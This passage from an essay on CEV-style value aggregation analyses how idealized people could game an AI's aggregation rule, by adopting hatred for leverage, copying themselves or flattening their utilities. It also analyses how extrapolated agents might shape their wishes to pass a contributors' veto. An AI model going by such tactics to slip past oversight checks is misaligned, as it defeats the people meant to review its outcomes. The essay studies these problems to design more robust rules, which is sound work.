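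Random dictatorships are the rules that remain, even though a random-dictator baseline caused the trouble in the parliament. Ruth's leverage in the parliament comes from the bargaining. If the lottery settled the matter, her hatred would get her a 1% chance of a hell that her original self dreads, and nothing in return. But the parliament needs bargaining to find compromises that a lottery would miss.

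The theorems show only that a rule can be manipulated under at least one possible combination of values, which might never arise. They also don't show which change of values would be rewarded. In Armstrong's example, Y only had to lose interest in a good compromise. To find out whether a rule rewards anything as drastic as hatred, we have to look at the details of the rule.

### Nash bargaining and indifference to risk

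The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that many economists use as their standard model of bargaining. It selects the outcome for which the product of the parties' gains is largest, counting gains from what each would get without a deal. Suppose two people are dividing one unit of some good and will get nothing if they disagree. One of them is risk-neutral, so her utility equals her share. The other dislikes risk, and his utility is the square root of his share s. The rule picks the s that maximizes

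√s × (1 − s),

which is 1/3. If he became risk-neutral too, the rule would maximize s × (1 − s), and he would get 1/2. By his original values, his utility would rise from about 0.58 to about 0.71. Someone who dislikes risk settles for less because he would rather have a small share for certain than gamble on a large one.

Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, works through an example with these shares, but the general result is older. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, considered two people dividing a single good, each of whom may claim to dislike risk or to be neutral about it, but not to enjoy it. Each does best by claiming to be neutral, whatever the other does, and if both claim this they split the good equally.

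Gómez saw no reason why people willing to misrepresent themselves should stop at claiming to be risk-neutral, so he also let them claim to enjoy risk. If their claims demand too much to be compatible, a coin toss gives everything to one of them. There is then no single best claim. The person with square-root utility could end up with anything from 1/4 to 1/2, and whoever can commit first chooses the division. If idealized people could change their values at different speeds, this would give them a reason to change quickly.

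When there are several goods, people can also misstate which ones they prefer, and the result can still be fair. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied equilibria (sets of claims that neither person would gain by changing alone) under a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's. One kind of equilibrium leads to the division that a market would produce if both people had the same income and traded according to their true values. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, obtained similar results for larger groups under further assumptions.

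People in these models care only about the goods they receive themselves. They can exaggerate their love of bread but can't claim to enjoy someone else's hunger, so the models exclude the kind of change that gave Ruth her leverage in the parliament. The models therefore don't show that it would do little harm for everyone to choose their values strategically.

### Adding up utilities

An AI could also skip the bargaining and choose the future with the highest total utility, but different people's utilities have no natural common unit. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) addressed this by rescaling each person's utilities so that the worst option counts as 0 and the best as 1, and then adding them up. They derived this method from weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for a good voting rule. The opening post of *CEV-inspired models* suggested using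 it for CEV.

In the discussion that followed, a participant pointed out that people would gain by flattening the ends of their utility functions, so that the scale was steeper around the outcomes they expected. Another participant imagined Alice and Bob, who both like cookies, but Bob also hates whippings. Alice gets more cookies than Bob, even if nobody is ever whipped, because Bob's hatred of whippings takes up most of his scale and cookies make little difference to his rescaled utility.

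This matters a lot if people dread hell. Under their original values, Ruth and the other 99 people all have scales running from hell at −100 to a favourite future at 1. Rescaling makes the gap between heaven and a wild universe 1/101 for each of the others, or 99/101 in total. Ruth's gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.5/101, so heaven wins easily.

Suppose Ruth stops distinguishing between heaven and hell, and cares only whether the universe stays wild. A wild universe now counts as 1 for her, and both heaven and hell count as 0. Her gap of 1 is slightly larger than the other 99 people's combined gap of 99/101, so the entire universe beyond Earth stays wild. By her original values, her result has improved from 0.5 to 1. She hasn't threatened anyone, and there is no danger of hell, because the other 99 still consider it the worst option. They lose because their fear of hell leaves so little of their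 scale for anything else. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about ways of combining utility functions, pointed out the same weakness, that the method gives overwhelming weight to moral theories that don't care about anything bad happening.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively recommends a different method, mainly for a person who is uncertain between moral theories. The method aims to give each theory, or each person, an equal say by rescaling their utilities to have the same variance, which measures how widely utilities spread around their average.

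In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that this would be disastrous for an AI serving billions of people. He imagines a man, Bob, who gives the highest utility to exactly one option and the lowest to all the others. Cederborg explains in general terms why Bob would win, and a rough calculation supports his conclusion. If there are N options, Bob's utilities have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1/√N, so rescaling it to 1 multiplies them by about √N. An ordinary person who considers half of the options close to the best and half close to the worst has a standard deviation of about 1/2, so rescaling only doubles her utilities. Bob therefore outweighs about √N/2 people like her.

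Bob would need about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options to outvote eight billion ordinary people. A person making an ordinary moral decision would have far fewer, but an AI could easily have more. Cederborg considers successor AIs in which each person's delegate has any number of votes from 0 to 10²⁰. Varying the votes of just two delegates gives about 10⁴⁰ designs. With that many options, Bob would get his way even if everyone else thought his option was the worst. The paper's two related methods, which measure spread by average distances instead of squared distances, would give him even more weight, equal to about N/2 or N/4 ordinary people, where N is the number of options.

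Cederborg presents Bob as having a very unusual mind, but a strategic person could copy his values. Ruth would only need to pick her favourite future and stop caring about the differences between the others.

### How much someone would need to know

These rules reward very different changes.

| Rule | Change it rewards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining from a random-dictator baseline | Wanting what others dread, while remaining open to a harmless deal | Ruth goes from 0.505 to at least 0.9 by her original values |
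| Nash bargaining | Becoming indifferent to risk | A share of 1/3 becomes 1/2 |
| Adding utilities after equalizing their range | Ceasing to distinguish between the expected outcome and worse ones | Ruth goes from 0.5 to 1 by her original values |
| Adding utilities after equalizing their variance | Caring about only one option | With N options, one person outweighs about √N/2 ordinary people |

The rules also differ in how much a person has to know about everyone else. In the parliament, Ruth has to know what the others dread and how much they would give up to avoid it. When readers asked Armstrong whether a liar must know the other person's utilities, he said yes, and that the liar must also know the options. If the AI equalizes ranges, Ruth has to predict which outcomes are serious contenders. If the real contest had been between heaven and hell, she would have lost her influence over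 it by coming to value the two equally.

Nash bargaining over a single good requires much less knowledge of others, because becoming risk-neutral is the best choice against any partner, provided the rule doesn't allow partners to enjoy risk. Kıbrıs notes that when there are several goods and each party's ranking of them is private, no claim is best against every opponent. Imitating Bob takes almost no knowledge of others, as long as most people have ordinary values and there are enough options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that equalizing variance resists strategic distortion in some circumstances when a party doesn't know the others' utilities, though its author admits to not fully understanding this result. Those circumstances can't include Bob's, since he wins without knowing what anyone else wants.

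Idealized people know whatever the AI knows, so they would usually know other people's present values. Predicting how those values will change is harder, because everyone may be responding to everyone else's changes. Suppose the AI equalizes ranges and the other 99 people stop distinguishing between hell and a wild universe. Heaven then beats a wild universe by 99 to 1, and Ruth's change gains her nothing. If the AI equalizes variance and two people each fix on a different future, their extra weight cancels out, and everyone else can choose only between those two futures.

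## The view that cleaning up the starting values is enough

Most rules that are good at finding compromises reward some change of values, so the builders of an AI may have to accept such a rule. They could still try to stop people from gaining by changing their values. The AI could look for strategic stances in actual people, remove them, and extrapolate only what remains. Ruth started without any hatred, so there was nothing to remove, but a supporter of this view can doubt that careful reflection would lead anyone to where Ruth ended up. Supporters have mostly made their case in passing, in online comments about CEV, so some of what follows is reconstruction.

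### Why reflection might remove strategic stances

A strategic stance is a means to something else. Arbital describes a person who wants revenge on a rival family. Suppose he became vengeful in a lawless town, where thieves soon took everything from any family that never hit back. If a powerful AI kept everyone safe, his vengefulness would protect nobody. He would probably let it go if he thought about what it was for.

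Yudkowsky made this sort of reflection a formal step in his 2004 essay. Before the AI works out Fred's volition, it checks whether Fred would want a given desire to count. Fred would disown his hatred of Steve, and someone who had worked himself into a rage before a negotiation might likewise disown the rage.

One commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* went further and guessed that no human's extrapolated wishes would be fanatical. The commenter thought that people who advocate eternal torture are confused and wouldn't endorse it on reflection. Cederborg replied that the parliament would still give the most influence to whoever had the most stable wish to hurt others. His reply doesn't refute the guess, but it explains why he wouldn't want a rule that is safe only if the guess is right.

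There isn't much evidence about what long reflection does to people. In a 2010 discussion of CEV, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, pointed out that moral philosophy has limited power to change things like the desire for status, even in very intelligent people who are interested in it. He saw little empirical support for the idea that thinking faster and knowing more would make a radical difference.

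### A dispute about whether fanaticism is a means

In 2025, Cederborg and a commenter argued about a related question under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, discussing a variant of the parliament in which delegates may consider only actions that leave nobody worse off than if there were no powerful AI. Cederborg imagined a believer who thinks a mind as powerful as an AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. The believer would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, however rich it made him. If even one heretic strongly objects to being punished, every possible AI leaves somebody worse off than having none, so there are no actions the delegates may consider.

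The commenter thought that the believer objected to a merciful AI only for instrumental reasons, and would drop the objection under extrapolation. He wouldn't mind such an AI if there were no heretics. Heretics already go unpunished today, and he tolerates trade that makes them better off. The commenter added that heresy might not mean anything once everybody knew the truth about the universe.

Cederborg answered that the believer can't be objecting to heretics going unpunished, since that happens with or without the AI. The believer objects to having someone unethical in charge, in itself. Cederborg pointed out that the parts of this attitude are common. People think that a trained firefighter has special duties at a burning building, many condemn anyone who gets along with a wrongdoer, and many care who holds power as well as what they do with it.

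The firefighter example also shows what is wrong with the commenter's main argument. She has no duty to rescue anybody when nothing is on fire, but that doesn't make her commitment to rescuing people a means to some other end. A value can apply only in certain circumstances and still be held for its own sake. The point about the universe is stronger, since some people's idea of heresy must rest on factual beliefs that could turn out to be false. But Cederborg needs only one believer among billions to keep the attitude. He expects it to be stable because it is simple, going directly from a particular outrage to a verdict with no reasoning in between that new facts could undermine. The commenter later gave only a 20% chance that the attitude wouldn't survive extrapolation.

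If Cederborg is right, some sincere fanatics will stay fanatical however much they reflect, and an input filter isn't meant to stop them. For strategic stances, though, the commenter's test is the right one, which is to remove the stance's purpose and see whether people still hold it.

The problem with this view is that extrapolation doesn't remove the purpose of extreme values. Vengefulness loses its use once an AI keeps the peace, but a hatred that wins someone a larger share of the future stays useful until the AI has read it. Someone who reflects on its purpose will find a reason to keep it. Yudkowsky's question about which desires should count doesn't help either, because Ruth adopted her hatred so that the AI would count it, unlike Fred, who wants the AI to ignore his.

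### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

If reflection won't remove such stances, the AI could remove them directly. Several proposals for doing so came in response to Wei Dai's short story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), which describes a different way of exploiting CEV. In the story, Dr. Evil has lost the race to build a powerful AI, and in a week his rivals will run CEV, giving every human being equal weight. He decides to scan his brain and make a trillion software copies of himself, which would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the total weight.

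He has room for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but identical files compress very well. In case CEV doesn't count identical copies as different people, he gives each one a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies are still nearly identical, so all trillion of them just fit.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter suggested that extrapolation would make Dr. Evil's present intentions irrelevant, and that he might even want to undo the trick. Another, Baughn, replied that it was safer to assume he would still be evil after reflection, perhaps because of brain damage.

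Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, proposed that the AI could commit itself to destroying the copies of anyone who tried this, so that nobody who understood the AI would bother. Wei Dai asked whose values would favor such a policy, given that Dr. Evil had 99% of the weight, and Alexander conceded that it wouldn't work. The builders therefore have to install any filter in advance, rather than leave the decision to the population that the AI has already counted. *CEV-inspired models* suggests that a rough first version of CEV should decide how the next version treats people who change their preferences to game the system. This has the same problem, because those people will help make the decision if the first version counts them.

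### Four input filters

Dr. Evil multiplies his votes without changing his values, but people can use similar filters against a change of values. Suppose that in 2040 a kind man called Owen learns that a parliament with a random-dictator baseline will decide the future. He pays a clinic to give him a genuine wish for hell. Like Ruth's, the wish is designed so that he will accept a harmless deal.

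The simplest filter is a cut-off date. Alexandros, a participant in the Dr. Evil discussion, suggested starting from when the idea of CEV was introduced. The AI would reconstruct Owen's mind as it was before he could have known about the rule, when he was still kind. Dr. Evil's copies wouldn't count because they didn't exist yet. He also couldn't gain by killing everyone else, which another participant saw as an easier plan, because his victims would still count. A third participant, Blueberry, suggested counting only people born before a date such as 2005. In Wei Dai's story this would exclude everybody under 40, although Blueberry expected those who counted to vote the others back in.

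Any date favors some groups over others. One critic asked why groups that grew between 1900 and 2000 should have more weight than they would have had in 1900, and why Dr. Evil's increase was any less legitimate than theirs. Gunnar_Zarncke replied that Dr. Evil had acted intentionally. This leads to a filter based on motive, which discounts changes people made to game the aggregation. When someone objected that nobody proposes adding millions of Carthaginians to make up for those Rome killed, Zarncke answered that the Romans weren't trying to influence CEV. He compared this to inheritance, where an heir who kills another heir after the estate's owner has died usually forfeits his share.

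With this filter, the AI would look at why Owen went to the clinic and ignore what the clinic did to him. But a motive filter can miss distortions that nobody intended. Alexandros imagined a scientist who splits himself into trillions of copies, each testing a different hypothesis, and plans to merge them again when one finds the answer. If CEV ran before the merger, he would have as much weight as Dr. Evil without having wanted it, though a cut-off date would prevent this.

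A participant in *CEV-inspired models* made a broader proposal, to cancel the effects of any decision that was influenced by its expected effect on the aggregation. Suppose that instead of visiting the clinic, Owen joins a hateful sect, mostly because he is lonely but partly because he expects to absorb its hatred and gain leverage from it. A motive filter might accept his new values because gaming the system isn't his main motive. Under the broader proposal, the AI would work out what Owen would have done if leverage had played no part in his decision, and use the values he would have had then. It is hard to say how far back the AI should trace such influences.

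The next suggestion in that discussion was an "easy" way to achieve the same thing. The AI works out what would have happened if everyone had believed it would use a rule that doesn't reward lying, such as a random dictatorship. It then applies a Pareto-optimal rule to the values people would have had in that history. If Owen had expected a random dictatorship, he would have stayed away from the clinic, because wanting hell could only have made hell more likely. The AI would therefore find him kind without having to examine his motives.

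This filter is the most ambitious of the four, because it seems to escape the voting theorems by combining the incentives of one rule with the compromises of another. It also requires the AI to simulate a history that never happened. People who expected a lottery to give one person the whole future might be more frightened than we are, and fear could change their values in ways unrelated to strategy.

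### Why the stance comes back

Suppose that one of these filters works perfectly, so that extrapolation begins with a kind Owen. He then learns everything the AI knows, including the rule F, and becomes able to rewrite his own values. His best choice of new values v still depends on his original values u, F and everyone else's values, so it is the same whether or not he once visited a clinic. The idealized Owen even has an advantage over the Owen of 2040, because he knows exactly what the others dread and how much they would give up to avoid it.

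The objection applies to all four filters. If the AI reconstructs someone from a time before CEV, that person will still hear about it during the extrapolation. A motive filter examines the reasons actual people had, but Owen's new reasons arise later. Cancelling the aggregation's influence on his past decisions doesn't stop it from influencing his next one. And if the AI imagines a history in which everyone expected a random dictatorship, that belief protects Owen only until he learns which rule the AI will really use.

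A two-person example shows how little a filter may change. Ines and Sol must agree on what to do with a barren planet, and they value the options as follows.

| Option | Ines | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All forest | 1 | 0.6 |
| All ocean | 0.6 | 1 |
| Half of each | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave it barren | 0 | 0 |

The AI rescales each person's values to run from 0 to 1, adds them up, and tosses a coin if two options tie. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the only change either person can make is to stop caring about anything except their favourite option, which then counts as 1 and everything else as 0.

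If both keep their original values, the mixed planet wins with a total of 1.8, against 1.6 for all forest or all ocean, and each person gets 0.9. But before the AI reads anyone's mind, Sol strategically takes a drug that makes him care only about the ocean. The totals are now 1.6 for ocean, 1 for forest and 0.9 for the mixture, so the whole planet becomes ocean. By his original values, Sol goes from 0.9 to 1, while Ines, who has never thought about strategy, falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

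An input filter undoes the drug. If the AI went straight on to add up their values, the mixed planet would win again and the filter would have done its job. But suppose it extrapolates them first, and each then decides alone whether to change. If Sol stays as he is, Ines can get 1 instead of 0.9 by caring only about forest. If Sol changes, she will get 0.6 by staying as she is. By changing too, she would force a coin toss between forest and ocean, which is worth

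(1 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.8

to her original self. She does better by changing in either case, and so does Sol, for the same reasons. The strategist and the innocent end up with the same v, except that one wants forest and the other ocean. The mixed planet, which both of them had thought nearly ideal, now scores 0.

Without the filter, Sol would have entered the extrapolation already caring only about the ocean. Ines would still have changed, and the AI would have tossed the same coin. So the filter doesn't change the result, and both people are worse off than if the AI had filtered their values and then left them alone.

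In the 2025 exchange, the commenter suggested that the AI could filter people's values again after the extrapolation by removing certain wishes from the extrapolated delegates. For example, they could want a man called Dave to stop cracking his knuckles, but they couldn't want him to suffer. This would catch a wish for hell no matter when someone had acquired it. Cederborg objected that people want terrible things to happen to others for many different reasons. He imagined George, who wants heretics to undergo some specific treatment simply because he feels the universe would be better arranged that way. George's wish doesn't refer to suffering, so the filter would let it through.

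Cederborg's George is sincere, but a strategist who knew what the AI would remove could imitate him. The permitted value most effective for bargaining might give nearly as much leverage as the most effective value overall. A filter on hostile wishes also wouldn't affect Ines and Sol, since neither wants to hurt anyone.

### What input filters can still do

Input filters work much better against copying. The AI compiles its list of people from the actual world, and nothing that happens in an extrapolation needs to add a name to it. If a filter removes Dr. Evil's copies at the start, his idealized self can't regain their votes by copying himself inside a hypothetical.

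Filters can also remove a reason for people today to damage themselves. Someone who visited Owen's clinic might live among other people for years, wishing them in hell, before any AI counted the wish. If he expected the AI to ignore the change, he would have no strategic reason to make it. Sol gains from his drug only if the AI takes people's values more or less as it finds them, because otherwise Ines changes too. But people today can't know how thoroughly a future AI will extrapolate them. If they trusted a filter, they could safely leave their values alone despite that uncertainty.

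Removing a stance can matter even if another one replaces it. Suppose Owen's clinic had carelessly turned him into a fanatic who would accept nothing but punishment for others. Without a filter, the idealized Owen would judge his options by those values and use his leverage to get people punished. With a filter, he starts out kind, and if he becomes hateful again, he will choose a hatred that leads to a harmless deal. He may have as much leverage either way, but with the filter he uses it for the ends he had before the clinic.

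An input filter could be enough if the extrapolation were too limited to include strategic thinking. When the helper in the lemonade example corrects a friend's belief about the refrigerator, the imagined friend doesn't consider how wishes will be aggregated. JGWeissman, another participant in the Dr. Evil discussion, had a similar idea when he proposed that the extrapolated wishes of a small group of moral philosophers should decide how to weight everyone else's. Critics seemed to picture the philosophers negotiating for the outcomes they preferred. He replied that the AI could simply ask the philosophers questions, such as whether it was fair to treat someone in a certain way, and get honest answers.

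People who only answer questions cannot bargain. They could still gain by changing what they honestly thought, so the AI would have to question them before they could rework themselves. A sincere Dr. Evil would also remain a problem. When someone suggested asking everybody what was fair, Vladimir Nesov, another participant, imagined one of the copies replying that, as an actually evil person, he honestly believed it was fair for Dr. Evil to rule the universe.

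A modest extrapolation is also harder to define than it seems. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay measures how far the AI has extrapolated by how easily the actual person would accept the result. At a "short distance" the person would readily agree after an explanation, while at a "medium distance" they would first need long education and argument. But by this measure, strategic stances can be only a short distance away. If somebody explained to today's Ruth that wanting hell would keep 80% of the resources wild and send nobody to hell, she might agree at once.

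So the builders would have to limit what the extrapolation changes. For example, it could correct people's ordinary factual mistakes without telling them the rule or letting them rewrite their values. That would give up much of what CEV was for. Yudkowsky counts removing Fred's wish to kill Steve as a medium-distance extrapolation, and an AI that only corrected Fred's factual mistakes might leave him still wanting Steve dead.

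## The view that strategy should be kept out of the extrapolation

The builders wouldn't need to limit the extrapolation so severely if they could let people learn and reflect but stop them from using what they learned to gain an advantage. A defender of CEV can argue that the idea of extrapolation already does this, because the AI is meant to find out what people want, and a wish adopted for leverage doesn't show that. For one part of his scheme, Yudkowsky has also proposed that when an idealized person starts to think strategically, the AI should delete the thought and continue as though it had never occurred.

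### Wishes as answers

Nobody seems to have set out the first argument in full, but the 2004 essay supplies much of it. When people asked how the AI would force everyone's wishes to cohere, Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't. It would try to find out what humanity wants, and might find nothing coherent. For each person, the AI would approximate what would happen if someone put new knowledge into their mind, had them think for a year, and watched what opinions they held after fifty years of growing up, and nobody would send the AI a message during this process. Yudkowsky said he would like his own choices to have some effect on the result, but not in a way he understood well enough to be tempted to manipulate his vote.

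If you ask a friend which film she would like to see, and she names one she dislikes because she expects you to insist on the opposite, her answer is a bargaining move and doesn't tell you what she would like. Ruth's case is harder because she really comes to want hell. But a defender of this view can reply that the AI was asking about Ruth as she was before she made herself hateful.

An article on extrapolated volition on LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives this reply a philosophical basis. It defines "right", as a given person uses the word, as whatever results from extrapolating that person's current mind. A pill that made you want to kill people wouldn't make killing right, because what is right depends on the mind you had before taking it. The article also distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a spinning pattern that hacks the brain. By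 this standard, leverage is not a valid argument for hell, because it gives Ruth a reason to want hell without showing that anything about hell is good.

### Ideal advisors

Philosophers have used the same kind of question to explain what is good for a person. *On the limits of idealized values* points out that people ask it in everyday life when they wonder what they would think if they understood a situation better or weren't blinded by some emotion. They don't usually wonder what they would think if holding a particular view gained them something.

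Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, who compared the philosophers' theories with CEV, give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of this person would not want to look it up, because they would already know. Several philosophers have therefore asked what the informed version would advise the actual person to do. The philosopher Connie Rosati calls their accounts ideal-advisor theories.

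In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is a version of Lonnie who knows everything about himself and his surroundings and never makes a mistake in choosing means to his ends. Railton argues that Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place.

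In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert (2016) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Michael Smith. A squash player has lost so badly that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A perfectly rational player would shake hands with her opponent. But the real player would lose control if she went near her opponent, so a rational advisor would tell her to leave the court.

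In Railton's theory, facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make water good for him, and his advisor, Lonnie-Plus, only reports them. Railton compares the advisor's opinion to a well-informed physicist's estimate of how fast a piece of uranium will decay, which reports a physical fact but doesn't cause it. He also warns that giving someone so much information may disturb their psychology and alter what we are trying to measure. A defender of CEV could describe Ruth's hatred as a disturbance of this kind, because the AI gave her a reason to change her wishes while trying to measure them.

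### What an advisor would say about the rule

Both advisors consider what will happen if the person takes their advice. Lonnie-Plus recommends wanting water because Lonnie will then drink some. Suppose the hotel has one bottle of water left and gives it to whichever guest hates milk the most. Lonnie-Plus would then want Lonnie to hate milk, even if milk would do him no harm, and this advice would be honest and well informed.

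An advisor to Ruth would be in the same position, because what Ruth wants affects what the AI does. If the AI asked Ruth-Plus what she would want Ruth to want, her best answer would be the redesigned hatred, which raises Ruth's result from 0.505 to at least 0.9 by her original values. Anyone who knows the aggregation rule therefore has a reason to answer Railton's question strategically, and an advisor with perfect means-end reasoning would see that reason. The incentive is weaker in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. There, a wish contributes more to coherence if people support it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, so anyone who knew this would have a reason to work up strong feelings.

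The defender can respond by having the AI ask only what is good for Ruth in itself, which Railton distinguishes from what is good because it serves her other interests. Ruth-Plus would then mention a wild universe and leave out hell. Tubert draws a similar line between desires. If you wake up wanting to be at the beach, an advisor takes that desire as given. But if you want to catch the number 5 bus because you mistakenly think it goes to the beach, the advisor can tell you to drop that desire. If Ruth wishes for hell to gain leverage, her wish is like the wish to catch the bus.

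However, this works only if the AI asks before Ruth redesigns herself. Afterwards she wants hell for its own sake, and would truthfully say so. Yudkowsky considers a related problem in a comment on the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want the AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. He would rather the AI used his current values to judge the desires he might acquire. He also describes the basic method of CEV as replacing a person's beliefs with the AI's more accurate ones and running the model of their decision-making again. The person modeled this way never takes any action, so Ruth couldn't redesign herself.

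But CEV is also supposed to improve people's values, as when the AI works out what Fred would want if he hated Steve less, so the AI needs a way to decide which improvements to make. If it makes every change that people approve of given their current values, it will make Ruth hateful, because she approves of what that gets her. It would have to count her approval of changes that make her a better person and ignore her approval of changes that get her a larger share. So even someone who regards extrapolated wishes as answers needs a way to set strategic reasons aside.

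### Can the advisor give one answer?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel argued that the whole approach is unworkable. One of his objections is that a person's outlook changes over time, so they have a different ideal advisor for each moment, and these advisors may disagree. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest that the different versions of a person could form a parliament in which they vote and trade. This would settle the disagreement, but it would also bring bargaining into the extrapolation of a single person. Ruth at 30 and Ruth at 60 might each gain by becoming more extreme before they negotiated.

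Rosati doubted that a fully informed advisor would have a standpoint at all. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her work, Rosati considers a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person, and an advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. If Rosati is right, though, an idealized Ruth might have no settled ends for leverage to serve. That would undermine the argument for re-adoption, but it would also undermine CEV, since the AI would have no wishes of hers to act on.

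Strategy would matter much less if all ideal advisors wanted the same things, because they would have little to bargain over. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that people whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would agree in what they wanted for its own sake. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says that argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully consider each other's premises, yet one becomes a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. To say which of them reasoned from bad premises, we would already have to know what is desirable, which is what agreement among ideal advisors was supposed to establish. Smith now puts his hopes in a different argument, about the nature of agents. Until someone shows that such an argument works, AI builders should expect idealized people to disagree.

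### Deleting the motive

Yudkowsky's practical measure is part of his answer to the case where 90% of extrapolated people would want to create artificial people and hurt them. On Arbital, he suggests giving a veto to the people who contributed to the project, in three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth as though nobody would check the result. It then extrapolates the contributors, giving more weight to those who contributed more, and they accept or reject everyone's wishes as a whole. They can't make detailed corrections.
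2. If the contributors reject the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards the parts of people that, given unchecked power, wouldn't bother to extrapolate other people's wishes or care about their welfare. The contributors vote on this fallback as well.
3. If they reject the fallback, the AI shuts down safely and people decide what to do next.

Yudkowsky would have the AI remove strategic thinking at each step. If anyone in the first extrapolation worries about the check, the AI should "delete that concern" from the extrapolation. When the contributors vote, it removes any thought that the fallback, or starting again after a shutdown, might suit them better. When it extrapolates people for the fallback, it removes any planning about how to pass the second vote.

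The instruction about the contributors is the easiest to understand. Suppose the contributors rate possible futures on a scale where anything below 0 is too horrible to allow. They rate the future that everyone's wishes lead to at 60, and the one the fallback leads to at 80. If they were strategic, they would reject the first future to get the second. With strategy deleted, they would consider only whether the first is tolerable, and would accept it. Otherwise they could use a veto meant for blocking horrible futures to get the future they prefer, although Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that an AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

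Yudkowsky's reason for deleting everyone else's worries is more technical. He says that the check might otherwise have a "UDT influence" on the extrapolation and on the actual future. Wei Dai, who wrote the Dr. Evil story, invented UDT, or updateless decision theory. Under more familiar theories, people should choose the best action in their current situation. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the best agent is instead the one with the best policy, a plan that assigns an action to every possible observation. The agent judges policies by the beliefs it had before observing anything.

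During the extrapolation, Viktor, one of the 90%, realizes that he is hypothetical and that the contributors would veto the world he wants. He might conclude that nothing he does matters because he isn't real. But if he reasons updatelessly, he will look for the policy that leads to the best results overall, including in the actual world, where the AI acts on what his hypothetical self wants. A good policy for him is to want slightly less cruelty whenever a check is coming, so that he just passes it. If the others do the same, the AI will find only these moderate wishes, the contributors will approve them, and the actual future will contain as much cruelty as the contributors will tolerate. If the AI deletes Viktor's worry about the veto, he wants the full amount of cruelty, the contributors reject it, and the fallback discards the part of him that wanted it.

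Yudkowsky noticed a related difficulty in 2004. The AI predicts what people will come to value, but its own decision will shape that future, so the calculation may be circular. He was still considering the order in which the AI should do its calculations. Deletion imposes an order, because it stops the later check from affecting the earlier wishes.

### Extending deletion to bargaining

Much like Ruth, Viktor changes what he wants in response to what the procedure will do with it. But Yudkowsky's instructions all concern the votes, and he doesn't tell the AI to delete people's thoughts about how to do well against one another. He even expects some bargaining, and thinks it fair that vegans should have to use some of their negotiating strength to protect animals.

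The AI could extend deletion to bargaining by separating the person from the delegate. It would work out what Ruth wants, deleting any thought about how her wants will affect the aggregation. It would then give those wants to a delegate, who could bargain as shrewdly as the rules allowed but couldn't change what she wants. This version of the view is a reconstruction, but it suits the parliament, where the pretence about the lottery is already a rule for delegates. Ruth would enter the negotiation with her original values and end up with 0.505. Ines and Sol would get their mixed planet, worth 0.9 to each.

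The 2004 essay requires the AI to extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated, so it matters whether they would accept having their strategies deleted. Ines and Sol would both rather the AI delete both their strategies, which gives them 0.9 each, than keep both, which gives them 0.8 each. Each would like it even better if the AI deleted only the other's. Ruth would object, because she would lose most of what she gained. So the builders can't rely on everyone's consent, and need some other reason to think that deletion is fair.

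### The veil of ignorance

John Rawls offered such a reason in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or idea of a good life. Since they don't know what they want or what they could threaten, they can't bargain in the usual sense. Rawls denied that dividing shares by "threat advantage" could be a principle of justice.

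Rawls criticized an example by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which two neighbours have to divide the evenings between them for music practice. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano. Matthew would rather they both played at once than have silence, while Luke would prefer silence. Braithwaite's theory of bargaining gives Matthew more evenings because of this difference. Rawls thought something had clearly gone wrong. Matthew isn't bluffing, and his advantage comes entirely from his tastes, as a sincere fanatic's does in the parliament.

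Someone who didn't know whether she would be Ruth or one of the other 99 would have a good reason to support deletion. If Ruth redesigns herself, each of the others gets at most 0.2. If the AI deletes her strategy, the lowest figure is Ruth's, at 0.505. This assumes that we can compare the figures between people, but the gap is large.

Builders might also adapt Rawls's veil of ignorance by hiding the aggregation rule from idealized people. This would reverse Rawls's arrangement, in which people know they are choosing the rules but don't know who they are. The AI can't hide people's values from them, because those values are what it is trying to find. So hiding the rule would have no effect on a sincere fanatic's values, whereas Rawls's veil would hide those values from the fanatic.

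Yudkowsky came closer to Rawls in 2004, when he imagined a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky tells everyone that he will delete their name from their advice before he reads it, so they can only recommend a general policy. That would stop Dennis, but it wouldn't stop Ruth, because her wish for hell doesn't mention her name.

### Can the AI hide the rule?

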